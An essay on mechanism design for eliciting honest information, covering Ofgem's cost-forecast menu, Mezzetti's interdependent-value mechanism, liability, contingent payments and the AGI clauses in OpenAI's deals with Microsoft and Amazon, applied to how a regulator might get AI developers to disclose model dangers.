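In *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), Ofgem compared what companies had asked for with what they then expected to spend by the end of the period. It found that the forecasts were systematically too high, by 1% to 23% depending on the type of network and on whether Ofgem had accepted the company's plan early.

The gap doesn't prove that the companies lied. Ofgem acknowledged that some of it could come from real savings and better service, and the comparison used companies' expectations partway through the period. Falling prices for materials or labour could also have made many honest forecasts too high at once. No one knows how large the gap would have been without the menu. But a company that expects to find savings should include them in its forecast, and honest mistakes would normally make some forecasts too high and others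 too low. Ofgem was concerned enough to reconsider the scheme.

One explanation is that exaggerating cost companies little. In Ofgem's example, a gas distribution company that spends £85 million receives £12.4 million if it forecast that amount and £12.1 million if it forecast £105 million. Exaggerating by £20 million therefore costs it only £300,000.

The electricity menu was about three times as strict, but the penalty was still small for a large company. UK Power Networks' forecast was 13.4% above Ofgem's estimate. If the company had really expected to spend only what Ofgem estimated, that forecast would have cost it roughly £26 million on a budget of almost £6 billion. The CMA's decision does not show that the company expected this.

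A company could also gain outside the menu by influencing Ofgem's estimate. The table treats the estimate of 100 as fixed, but Ofgem set it by comparing the plans of all 14 local networks, starting from the level that only the cheapest quarter beat. Suppose a company that expects to spend 100 forecasts 110, which raises Ofgem's estimate to 100.5. The company loses about 0.25 for the exaggeration but gains 0.3 from the higher estimate, because it keeps 60% of the extra allowance. A small influence on the estimate can therefore make lying profitable, much like the investors' favour in the Soviet scheme. One change Ofgem considered in 2018 was meant to make the menu less sensitive to such influence.

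An AI regulator would probably depend even more on what developers tell it. Ofgem had 14 similar networks and years of spending records to compare. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the next model may have abilities that no earlier one had. If the regulator's estimate of the next model's score comes mostly from the developers, they can shift the figure it judges them against.

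The companies also had to choose from the menu before seeing its final numbers. Ofgem had explained how the scheme would work, but published those numbers only after the companies had submitted their plans. It then raised the break-even point, the forecast at which a company that spends what it forecast gets neither a reward nor a penalty. Ofgem had planned to set this point at its own estimate of efficient costs, but set it 2.9% higher. This reduced the net upfront penalty from about £290 million to £3 million across the ten networks whose plans Ofgem had not accepted early.

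British Gas Trading, which pays the networks' charges, appealed. It argued that the companies had already submitted their plans, so a more generous menu couldn't improve them, and that companies would expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that it had lowered its estimate of efficient costs in a way the companies had no reason to expect, and that removing every reward as a result would discourage good forecasts in future.

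The CMA allowed the change in principle but found that it went too far. By Ofgem's reasoning, only the four cheapest networks should have been below the cut-off for an upfront reward, but six were. *Electricity distribution*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, records this part of the appeal as partially upheld. The change did not alter each company's best forecast, but a company that expects the regulator to rewrite the menu later has less reason to choose carefully from it.

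### What Ofgem used instead

In 2018 Ofgem considered three replacements. One was a simpler and stricter version of the same menu, published in advance. Under that version, exaggerating by £20 million in the earlier example would have cost the company £2 million instead of £300,000. Ofgem worried that even a fairly small difference between its estimate and a company's forecast could lead to a severe upfront penalty, which might fall on an honest company if Ofgem's estimate was wrong.

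Another option came from the water regulator, Ofwat. A company that forecast 10% more than Ofwat's estimate would keep 40% of any saving and bear 60% of any overspend, while one that forecast 10% less would keep 60% of any saving and bear 50% of any overspend. There was no upfront payment. A company would never earn less by forecasting lower, whatever it ended up spending, so it would always do best to claim very low costs. Only the fear that the regulator would use the claim to cut its allowance would stop it. Ofgem described this option as aiming for ambition and the stricter menu as aiming for accuracy.

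The third option made the company's share of savings depend on how well Ofgem could check its costs. In Ofgem's example, a company asks for 1,000, of which Ofgem can check 600 against past spending or other companies. The company keeps 50% of savings on that part and nothing on the rest, for an overall share of 30%. It therefore gains by supporting its forecast with evidence that an outsider can verify.

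Ofgem later proposed a version of this approach for the local electricity networks, with a separate reward or penalty for the quality of the whole business plan (Oxera, 2020). Companies would keep between 15% and 50% of savings under the new rules, compared with 53% to 58% for most of them before (Oxera, 2021). This makes exaggeration less profitable. At the bottom of the new range, a company that gets £100 million of unnecessary spending past Ofgem keeps £15 million, rather than £50 million or more under the old menu. But it also keeps only 15p of each pound it saves through better management. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations Impact Assessment* (2022) lists weaker cost-cutting among the risks of its decisions, and justifies the rates on the grounds that the companies know much more than the regulator.

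The companies still ask for more than Ofgem will allow. Oxera (2025) found that Ofgem approved 85% of the basic spending they requested in the December 2025 settlement for gas and electricity transmission and gas distribution, compared with 84% in the previous round. Ofgem also rejects spending that companies sincerely plan but that it considers wasteful or poorly justified, so the rejected 15% does not measure dishonesty. The rewards and penalties for business plans were small, at most about 0.12 percentage points of return on equity either way, and six of the eight companies received a reward.

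## Payments based on everyone's realised gains and losses

Ofgem asked each network company what it would spend, whereas a regulator that asks an AI developer about danger wants to know what a release would do to everyone else. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into banks' computer systems. This changes what the release is worth to banks, their customers and any rival that trains its models in a similar way. But only the developer knows about the discovery, so none of the others can tell the regulator.

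Economists call such values interdependent, because what a decision is worth to one party depends on what another party knows. *Efficient allocation with informational externalities* gives the example of a government that can sell an oil field or extract the oil itself. The firm that wants to buy the field knows how much oil it may hold, and that amount also affects what the government would earn by keeping the field.

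If values were not interdependent, the regulator could use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method. Each party states what every option is worth to it, and the regulator picks the option with the highest total. It then pays each party the total value the others stated for that option, minus an amount the party can't influence. A party's own gain plus its payment rises and falls with everyone's total, so it wants the regulator to find the best option and has no reason to lie. But banks can't state what they would lose from a danger they have never heard of.

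### What announcements alone cannot achieve

Suppose release is worth $1 billion to the fictional developer whether its model is dangerous or safe. A dangerous model would cost everyone else $3 billion, while a safe one would bring them $500 million. The regulator wants the model released only if it is safe, and it pays the developer according to what the developer announces.

Boutilier's rule would pay the developer $1 billion more for announcing danger than for announcing safety, which is the only difference that gives it no reason to lie. A developer with a dangerous model would hide the danger if the difference were smaller, and a developer with a safe model would claim that it was dangerous if the difference were larger.

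Suppose the dangerous model is also more capable, so that releasing it is worth $1.2 billion to the developer. The difference would have to be at least $1.2 billion and at most $1 billion, which is impossible, so any payment that persuades the developer to hold back a dangerous model would also persuade it to hold back a safe one.

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proves that this problem is general. A scheme whose payments depend only on what the parties announce can't always pick the option with the highest total value if a party has private information both about its own gain and about effects that fall only on others. Two developers that would earn the same from release face the same choice, even if one's model is far more dangerous, so the regulator can't use payments to tell them apart. Larger payments don't help, because the proof already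 allows payments of any size.

The main theorem covers a case that looks easier, in which a party knows one number for each option and the regulator has one payment for each option. Suppose a developer knows how well its model would perform under a full release and under a restricted one. An extra point of performance is worth the same to the developer under either release, but is worth twice as much to society under the restricted release as under the full one. The regulator would give up two points under full release for one under restricted release, while the developer would trade them one for one. A payment can make one release more attractive to the developer by a fixed amount, but can't change that one-for-one rate. For some combinations of the two numbers, the developer will therefore prefer the release that is worse for society. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the conflict disappears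 only if the private and social rates happen to match.

A more useful exception applies when a single number can summarise everything the developer knows. Payments can then work if changes in that number that benefit the developer also benefit society. The reliability of safeguards might be such a number, because better safeguards make a release more profitable for the developer and safer for everyone else. A capability that raises both profit and danger does not meet this condition.

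### Mezzetti's two reports

These schemes fix the payments before anyone has felt the effects of the decision. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, shows that waiting makes an efficient scheme possible. His mechanism has four steps:

1. Each party announces what it knows.
2. The regulator takes the decision that would have the highest total value if the announcements were true.
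3. The parties experience the results, and each reports what it gained or lost.
4. Each party receives the sum of the gains and losses that the others reported, minus a fixed amount that its own reports can't change.

The table shows what the developer can expect, leaving out the fixed amount and assuming that the others report their results truthfully.

| Model | Announcement | Decision | Developer's own gain | Payment (others' gain or loss) | Developer's total |
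|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Safe | Release | $1 billion | −$3 billion | −$2 billion |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | Delay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Safe | Safe | Release | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Safe | Dangerous | Delay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The developer would lose $2 billion by hiding that a model is dangerous and $1.5 billion by claiming that a safe model is dangerous, so it tells the truth in both cases. The last column is the total gain or loss for everyone, so the developer wants whatever is best overall. This is still true if the dangerous model is worth $1.2 billion to the developer, and the regulator doesn't need to know that figure in advance.

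The adviser described earlier, who had a 1% share of the public's gains and losses, also recommended the right decision, but had no other stake. A developer already keeps all of its own gain, so if it bore only 1% of everyone else's losses, it would make $970 million by hiding the danger.

The mechanism also works when harm is uncertain. Suppose the harmful event would cost others $14.5 billion, and a release without it would bring them $500 million. Release is then worthwhile overall only if the chance of harm is below 10%, the release limit in the running example. If the developer believes the chance is 30%, it expects a total loss of $3 billion from release and prefers a delay. If it believes the chance is 5%, it expects a total gain of $750 million and prefers to release.

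However, a developer that believes the chance is 30% would get the same delay and the same payment whether it announced 30% or 60%. It has a reason to lead the regulator to the right decision, but no strict reason to state the exact probability.

*Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) shows that the parties also have the right incentives to gather information beforehand. Suppose the developer in the table thinks its model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Releasing it untested would lose $250 million on average, so without a test the developer would accept a delay and get nothing. A conclusive test would let it release the model if it is safe, which would raise its average total to $750 million. The developer would therefore pay up to $750 million for the test, which is what the test is worth to everyone combined.

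### Why would anyone report a loss truthfully?

The developer's payment depends on the gains and losses that other people report after the decision, but those people's payments don't depend on their own reports. Mezzetti's mechanism needs this rule because people who were paid more for reporting larger losses would exaggerate. Under the rule, they neither gain nor lose by telling the truth.

Any outside motive can then determine what they report. A rival could overstate its losses from a safe release by $1.6 billion at no cost to itself, turning the developer's total from a gain of $1.5 billion into a loss of $100 million. A developer that expected this would not release the model.

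*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) proposes a payment rule meant to make honesty strictly better than lying. The rule deducts the square of the difference between the result each party reports and the result that the original announcements imply for it. If everyone announced the truth, a party avoids the deduction only by reporting the result it actually experienced.

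The penalty creates a new problem when a developer lies. Suppose a developer announces that a dangerous model is safe, which implies that the public will gain $500 million from its release. The regulator releases the model, and the public loses $3 billion. The public's representative pays a penalty for reporting the loss but nothing for confirming the false gain. If the representative confirms the gain, the developer collects $500 million on top of its own $1 billion gain instead of paying $3 billion.

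Nath and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the parties can see one another's announcements, because each party then does best by confirming a lie. Keeping the announcements secret would not help much with a release decision, because if the regulator releases only models whose developers call them safe, releasing a model reveals that its developer called it safe.

Their model also assumes that truthful announcements determine exactly what each party will gain or lose. If a developer honestly announces a 5% chance of harm and the harm occurs, the victims' true losses will be far from the average that the announcement implied, and they would pay a penalty for reporting them. The 2015 mechanism is also designed for repeated decisions about which participants to select for a task, and it requires that anyone who isn't selected be unaffected. It therefore can't cover harm to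 bystanders, the people a regulator most wants to protect. An earlier version by Nath and Zoeter, for a single decision, did not need this restriction.

A regulator would probably do better to rely on evidence such as insurance claims, repair bills and audits than to ask the parties how much they lost. The indifference would then matter less, but somebody would have to measure the losses.

### Counting the losses and finding the money

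In theory, each party observes its own gain or loss. In practice, a bank that suffers a cyberattack may never learn whether an AI model was involved, or which one, and attacks would have caused some losses even without the release. In the simple example, the developer still reveals the danger if the regulator can trace half of the $3 billion to its model, because it would pay $1.5 billion for a release worth $1 billion. If the regulator can trace only a quarter, the developer pays $750 million and does better by hiding the danger. Deaths and slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in online information, are even harder to include in the total.

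Several developers may also contribute to the same harm. Suppose four models together cause the $3 billion loss, and delaying any one of them would have prevented it. If the regulator splits the loss equally, each developer pays $750 million and earns $1 billion, so all four release their models. Mezzetti's rule charges each developer for the whole loss, so the charges total $12 billion, though it also credits each developer with the others' gains. This assumes that developers can pay, which may not be true after a disaster.

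When a release is safe, the regulator owes the developer the $500 million that others gained. It can recover this money through the fixed amounts, but a developer that honestly reports danger and accepts a delay would also have to pay a fixed charge of $500 million, so it would rather not take part. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, find a similar problem between a buyer and a seller. In their example, Mezzetti's type of mechanism produces honest reports and efficient trades but never guarantees that both sides want to participate.

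Mezzetti shows that the budget can balance when everyone is honest. In one of his examples, two drillers want the same tract, and only the first knows how much oil it holds. Suppose the true quantity makes the tract worth 3 to the first driller and 4 to the second. If the first driller announces the true quantity, the second gets the tract and pays 4, the profit that quantity implies. The first driller receives 4, the profit that the second later reports. If the first driller understates the quantity so that the implied profit is only 2.8, the second pays 2.8 and the first still receives 4. The lie doesn't change the first driller's payoff, but the organiser has to cover the missing 1.2.

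Collusion would cost the regulator more. Two developers could each report an imaginary $1 billion gain from the other's release, and each would collect an extra $1 billion. A developer could also bribe the people who report losses. Before the release, these people might demand at least $3 billion for accepting the harm, which is more than the developer could gain. Once the harm has happened, a false report costs them nothing, and changing their report from a $3 billion loss to a $500 million gain is worth $3.5 billion to the developer. If the developer expects to buy such reports cheaply, it will release the dangerous model.

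### The likeness to strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, even if they took every reasonable precaution. A developer that releases the dangerous model would owe $3 billion in damages, the same amount Mezzetti's mechanism charges it. A liable developer has no reason to ignore what it knows, and the court doesn't have to establish what the developer believed when it released the model. Jehiel and Moldovanu trace the idea of charging people for their effects on others to the economist Pigou.

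Unlike these payments, liability charges a developer for harm without paying it for benefits to others. In the example with a $14.5 billion harm, release is worthwhile overall if the risk is below 10%. A developer that owes damages but receives nothing for the $500 million benefit would release only if the risk is below about 6.9%. It would hold back some models that are worth releasing, unless it could charge the people who benefit.

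Damages go to the victims, which gives them a reason to report harm but also to exaggerate it, so the court has to check their claims. In Mezzetti's mechanism, the developer's payment doesn't go to victims according to the losses they report, which removes the reward for exaggeration. But a legislature might find it hard to defend charging a company $3 billion without promising compensation to the people it harmed.

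Liability doesn't require the developer to announce anything, so outsiders can infer from a model's release only that the developer considers the risk acceptable. An emergency service that wants to know whether the risk is 1% or 6% still has to ask, and the developer's answer doesn't change the damages it would owe.

### Using a later signal instead of the harm

A regulator may not need to measure everyone's losses if it can observe something related to what the developer knew. *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988) studies a buyer contracting with a seller who alone knows its costs. After they sign the contract, both see a public signal related to those costs, such as the performance of a similar firm. Under certain conditions, the buyer can do as well as if it had known the costs from the start.

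The contract attaches a bet to each announcement. An honest seller expects to break even on the bet, while a dishonest one expects to lose at least as much as it gains from lying. *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) gives formulas for the two sides of the bet, which are easy to apply to the fictional developer.

Let *a* be the chance of a later warning sign if the model is dangerous, *b* the chance if it is safe, and *V* the value of release. A developer that announces safety pays a charge if the warning appears and receives a reward if it doesn't:

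charge = *V* × (1 − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), and reward = *V* × *b*/(*a* − *b*).

With these amounts, the bet costs a developer with a dangerous model exactly *V* on average, so a slightly larger bet makes honesty strictly better for the developer. In the table, *V* is $1 billion.

| Later warning | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Charge if it appears | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
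| Alarm from a good test | 80% | 20% | $1.3 billion | $333 million |
| Alarm from a weak test | 55% | 45% | $5.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| The harmful event itself | 30% | 5% | $3.8 billion | $200 million |
| A rare disaster | 1% | 0.1% | $111 billion | $111 million |

The charge grows without limit as the two chances get closer, because the regulator divides by the gap between them. A bet on a good test therefore needs much smaller payments than a bet on a rare disaster, and the result can arrive sooner. But the regulator has to know in advance how often the test catches dangerous models. If it designs the bet for a test that catches 80% of them and the test catches only 60%, lying costs the developer about $667 million and wins it a release worth $1 billion. A developer that can influence the test, for example by training its model to pass, can create this error itself.

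With more than two kinds of developer, the bets become harder to design. One of Riordan and Sappington's conditions is that the signal can take at least as many values as the private information. Danau and Vinella find that the middle announcements are the hardest to design bets for. If developers may believe the risk is 5%, 15% or 30%, the bet attached to 15% must deter those who believe 30% from understating the risk and those who believe 5% from overstating it. A bet with three possible payments can sometimes do this when one with two cannot. If the seller can't afford the losses the bets require, the buyer's best contract no longer achieves the efficient level of production.

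The later signal can also come from other developers. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) studies auctions in which bidders know something about one another that the seller doesn't, and shows when the seller can earn as much as if it knew what each bidder was willing to pay. If developers use similar methods, one company's discovery of a danger makes it more likely that its rivals have found the danger too. The regulator could then use a rival's announcement as the signal, without waiting for any harm. Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each party's private information is unrelated to the others'.

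Even so, the payments can become very large when the relationship is weak. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that the seller can no longer capture the full value if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability. The problem is especially bad when only one developer has discovered a danger, because its rivals' announcements may contain little or no information about it.

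*An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023) applies the idea to telecoms firms whose radio signals interfere with one another. The authority pays each firm according to how its private information relates to what the others announce, and publishes the combined forecast. The firms then state their own values and interference costs, and the authority allocates the radio spectrum. Any deficit shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. The design also assumes that a firm without spectrum can't be hurt by the others, which again leaves out bystanders.

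A small group of developers could also agree on what to announce. Suppose a rival announces danger 80% of the time when a developer's model is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe. The developer then faces the bet in the first row of the table. If two developers with dangerous models both announce safety, neither triggers the other's charge, and each collects $333 million and releases its model.

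## Earn-outs, royalties and contracts that turn on AGI

Companies make similar bets in ordinary sales when they let part of the price depend on later results. If a buyer and an owner disagree about a product still in development, they can agree on a smaller price now and a further payment, called an earn-out, if the product reaches a milestone. When the company for sale has many public shareholders, the buyer can instead give each of them a contingent value right, which pays out on the same kind of event.

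### A company with two prices

Suppose a small company is worth $150 million to a buyer if its product wins official approval within three years, and $50 million if it doesn't. The owner has a good idea of the chance of approval, but the buyer has none. A confident owner believes the chance is 70% and won't sell for less than $90 million. A doubtful owner believes it is 30% and would accept $60 million. The buyer thinks the owner is equally likely to be confident or doubtful.

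The buyer offers $70 million in cash, or $40 million in cash plus $80 million on approval.

| Owner's belief | Fixed price | Expected value of the milestone offer | Owner's choice | Buyer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $70 million | $96 million | Milestone offer | $24 million |
| 30% | $70 million | $64 million | Fixed price | $10 million |

The buyer makes $17 million on average. With a single cash price it would make $10 million, whether it paid $90 million and bought from both kinds of owner or paid $60 million and bought only from the doubtful kind.

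These two offers form a menu, like the one Ofgem gave the networks, but the buyer learns only whether the owner puts the chance of approval above or below 37.5%. The buyer could learn more by letting the owner name any milestone payment *M* and cutting the cash price by *M*² ÷ $200 million. This applies the quadratic rule to a purchase price, so an owner that believes the chance is *p* does best by naming *p* × $100 million. The confident owner would ask for $70 million on approval and give up $24.5 million in cash.

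An owner may also take the cash for reasons unrelated to the product, such as debts due next month or a dislike of risk, or because it distrusts the buyer. If the confident owner thinks there is an even chance that the buyer will shelve the product after the sale, its 70% estimate falls to 35%. It then takes the fixed price, if it sells at all, and the buyer wrongly concludes that it doubts the product.

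That distrust may be justified. Approval makes the company worth $100 million more to the buyer, but the buyer then owes the former owner $80 million. It will therefore spend at most $20 million to secure approval, whereas without the earn-out it would spend up to $100 million. A contract can require the buyer to make a reasonable effort, but a court may then have to decide how hard the buyer tried. If the former owner instead stays in charge until the deadline, they have a reason to pursue the milestone and neglect everything else. At an AI company, that could mean tuning a model to pass one test while postponing work on its safeguards.

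### Bids that share the winner's income

In an auction, the buyers usually have private information that the seller lacks, and the seller can make up for this by tying payments to later results. Ball and Pekkarinen (2024), in *Optimal Auction Design with Contingent Payments and Costly Verification*, credit Hansen (1985) and Riley (1988) with first observing that a seller can raise more this way than with cash bids.

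Suppose two firms want a government licence that requires an investment of $20 million. Firm A would then earn $120 million and firm B $80 million. The higher bidder wins but pays on the terms at which the other firm dropped out.

| What the firms bid | Where B drops out | What A pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $60 million | $60 million |
| A share of income | 75% | $90 million |
| The income the winner keeps before the rest goes to the government | $20 million | $100 million |

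B's bid sets the terms in every row. Under cash bidding, A pays what the licence is worth to B. Under the other two, A's payment depends on its own income, which is higher than B's, so the government collects part of the difference even though it didn't know about it beforehand.

Finance theorists call a payment steeper if it rises faster with income. The bids in the last row are the steepest, and they in effect give the government a call option, the right to everything above a fixed sum. DeMarzo and co-authors (2005) found that steeper payments generally raise more money. When bidders differ only in their private information, a call-option auction in which the winner pays its own bid raises the most among the efficient auctions they compared. Che and Kim (2010) found an exception when the firms that would earn the most from the asset also give up the most by taking it. This exception might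 well apply to AI developers, since the company that could make the best use of a licence may also have the most valuable other work for its engineers.

The table treats each firm's income as fixed, so it leaves out how the payments weaken a firm's incentive to raise that income. With a 75% share going to the government, A keeps 25 cents of each extra dollar, so it will spend $1 million on an improvement only if the improvement raises its income by more than $4 million. The payment in the last row raises the most in the table, but A keeps nothing above $20 million and has no reason to improve anything.

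In the extreme case, the seller can observe the winner's income and charge any amount. It can then charge the winner's bid plus the difference between the winner's income and that bid, in a design similar to one by Crémer in 1987. The winner ends up with zero whatever it bids, so it may as well bid its honest expectation. But because it doesn't gain by being honest, any outside motive could change its bid, as with the loss reports in Mezzetti's mechanism.

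### Royalties on income that only the buyer sees

Sellers often can't observe the income their payments depend on. In 2017 Cardiva Medical bought some products from a medical device developer for $100,000 plus a 5% royalty on sales, up to a total royalty of $7.5 million, a cap reached at $150 million in sales. Cardiva had to report its sales every quarter, and the seller could send an independent accountant to check the figures.

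Ball and Pekkarinen work out the best auction for a seller that has to pay for audits. The winner pays some cash upfront, later reports its income, and owes a royalty that rises linearly with income up to a cap. The seller audits the winner only if it claims to owe less than the cap, and collects any unpaid royalties it finds. A bidder that expects a higher income pays more upfront and gets a lower cap.

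If there is only one buyer, the seller can post a menu of upfront prices and caps. Suppose it offers the products with a 5% royalty on either of these terms:

| Offer | Total cost if sales are $60 million | Total cost if sales are $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million upfront, royalty capped at $7.5 million | $5 million | $9.5 million |
| $6 million upfront, royalty capped at $2.5 million | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |

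A buyer takes the second offer if it is sure of selling more than $130 million worth, and the first if it is sure of selling less. The confident buyer therefore pays more cash at the start, while the confident owner in the earlier example accepted less. An outsider can't learn anything from a preference for cash without knowing which side has the private information.

Royalties also discourage some effort. A company that owes 5% of its sales won't make a sale if its profit before the royalty is less than 5% of the price. The cap removes this problem for a company that is sure to exceed it, because one more sale doesn't add to what it owes. Ball and Pekkarinen predict lower caps where audits are expensive, for example when the buyer is in another country. Auditing the income from an AI model could be very expensive if it came from several business lines and many countries.

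### The largest penalty a bidder will accept

A buyer or user can also show confidence by accepting a penalty for failure. In *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization*, Ma, Meir and colleagues (2018) study people who reserve rooms or laboratory equipment and then don't use them. In one of their auctions, each person bids the largest penalty they would accept for not using the reservation. The highest bidder gets the reservation and pays the second-highest bid only if they don't use it.

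A bidder that gains *v* from using the reservation, and will be able to use it with probability *p*, accepts a penalty of up to

*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

A government could auction time on a public supercomputer in this way. If the slot was worth $10 million to each developer that could use it, a developer that was 90% sure its model would be ready would accept a penalty of up to $90 million, while one that was 50% sure would accept only up to $10 million.

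The bid rises so quickly with *p* that it separates reliable developers from unreliable ones very well if the slot is worth the same to all of them. But a developer that was only 50% sure and valued the slot at $90 million would also bid $90 million. Because the stake is again unknown, the government can't tell the two developers apart from their bids.

The penalty also changes what the winner does later. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a person who would be charged $15 for missing a site visit will attend unless attending costs them more than $15. That is the purpose of the charge when a laboratory would otherwise be half empty. But to avoid a $50 million penalty, a developer might start a training run before finishing its safety checks. Ma and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the best maximum penalty equals what society gains from the use of the resource, so it should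 be low or zero where haste does harm.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement that would have taken money and rights away from Microsoft, the investor, if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves a court to decide what counts as most work and which humans to compare.

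A more concrete definition is known only from press reports. In December 2024 The Information, citing documents given to investors, reported on a 2023 agreement between the companies. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

Counting profits is easier than having a panel compare a model with human workers. But as reported, the systems only had to be able to generate the money, so someone would still have had to forecast profits. Profits also measure something other than skill. A modest model with a billion subscribers could pass the test, while a far more capable one would earn nothing if OpenAI kept it off the market for safety reasons.

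Microsoft and OpenAI then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, as Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October 2025. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that they had amended the agreement.

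| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
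| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | Mainly on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause has been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. This is an inference, because Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI. The inference is safe for the revenue payments and the exclusive rights, but less so for the research methods, because Microsoft's rights to them could still end early under the October terms.

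### What a declaration would have been worth

Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI. Once the panel agreed, OpenAI would owe no share of later revenue and Microsoft would lose its rights to the research methods. Microsoft therefore had reasons to hope there would be no declaration, but its stake of about 27% in OpenAI weakened them. If OpenAI stopped paying $1 billion of revenue share and its value rose by the same amount, Microsoft would lose $1 billion and recover $270 million through its shares. A declaration would also have ended a limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology.

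The panel made a self-serving declaration less likely to succeed, but Microsoft announced no penalty for making one. Suppose a verified declaration was worth $10 billion to OpenAI. If a rejection cost nothing, OpenAI would gain on average by declaring AGI whenever the panel had any chance of agreeing, although a rejection might embarrass it. If a rejection cost $10 billion, OpenAI would declare only when it thought the panel was more likely than not to agree, so a declaration would be some evidence of what OpenAI believed. But it would come when OpenAI thought it already had AGI, which is too late for a government that wants a forecast.

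The panel would also have needed fixed tests, since a model's score can depend heavily on test conditions. The announcement didn't include any tests or explain who would choose the experts.

The April amendment may look like a forecast of when AGI will be verified, because that date determined how much OpenAI would have paid under the old terms. Suppose OpenAI's revenue share was $4 billion a year from the start of 2027, with no cap. Under the old terms, it would have paid $8 billion if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028 and $32 billion if it did so at the end of 2034. Under the new terms, it would have paid $16 billion in both cases. A company that expected verification before the end of 2030 would therefore have wanted to keep the old terms.

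OpenAI agreed to the new ones, but it got other things in return, including the cap and the freedom to sell on any cloud. It may also have wanted to avoid a long dispute over the panel's verdict. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Nobody can infer when OpenAI expected AGI without knowing what each change was worth to each company. The two companies may have learned a good deal from the negotiations, but outsiders learned very little.

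AGI could also make the money a contract pays out less useful. Willison cites a joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI pays its investors the most they are entitled to, then builds an AI that makes everyone so well off that nobody needs the money. Even a smaller drop in the usefulness of money would distort any bet on AGI, much as a stake in the outcome distorts a cautious company's forecast. Someone who believes the chance of AGI is 50%, but expects a dollar to be half as useful to them afterwards, will bet as if the chance were 33%.

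### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI and another $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy all of them once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The commitment was due to end on 31 December 2028.

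A listing was certainly one trigger, but the evidence that AGI was another comes from press reports. The Information published *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* while the companies were still negotiating, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. In the published contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the milestone is termed a "Mandatory Funding Event" and its definition is blacked out.

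GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* takes a remark by Sam Altman as a sign that AGI was not the trigger for payment. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". His remark doesn't settle whether AGI was the trigger, because under the reported terms reaching AGI would have started Amazon's payments, not stopped them.

Amazon had paid the whole amount by the end of July. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek article that draws on the Financial Times, states that neither condition had been met. The article describes the milestone as something like the launch of an innovative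 product, which is much easier to achieve than AGI.

Amazon probably made the first payment by choice. A Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares five business days after OpenAI's notice, unless the law or another condition of the contract held up part of the purchase. Amazon bought well under half of them in the second quarter. The second payment, which completed the purchase, could have been voluntary or compulsory. Neither payment is evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI.

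OpenAI would have gained less than $35 billion from declaring the milestone, because it had to hand over shares in return at a price fixed in February. If the shares had risen by a quarter since then, it would have received $35 billion for shares worth $43.75 billion. It would want to trigger the purchase mainly if it needed the cash soon or thought the shares were worth less than the agreed price. Amazon was well protected in any case, since the events that could force it to buy would probably raise the value of the shares.

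OpenAI was also responsible for telling Amazon that the milestone had been reached. The public version of the contract doesn't show whether anyone else had to confirm it, though either company could have taken a dispute to a Delaware court. If the milestone was AGI, then for two months OpenAI had two contracts under which it could gain by declaring AGI, one by ending payments to Microsoft and the other by bringing in cash from Amazon.

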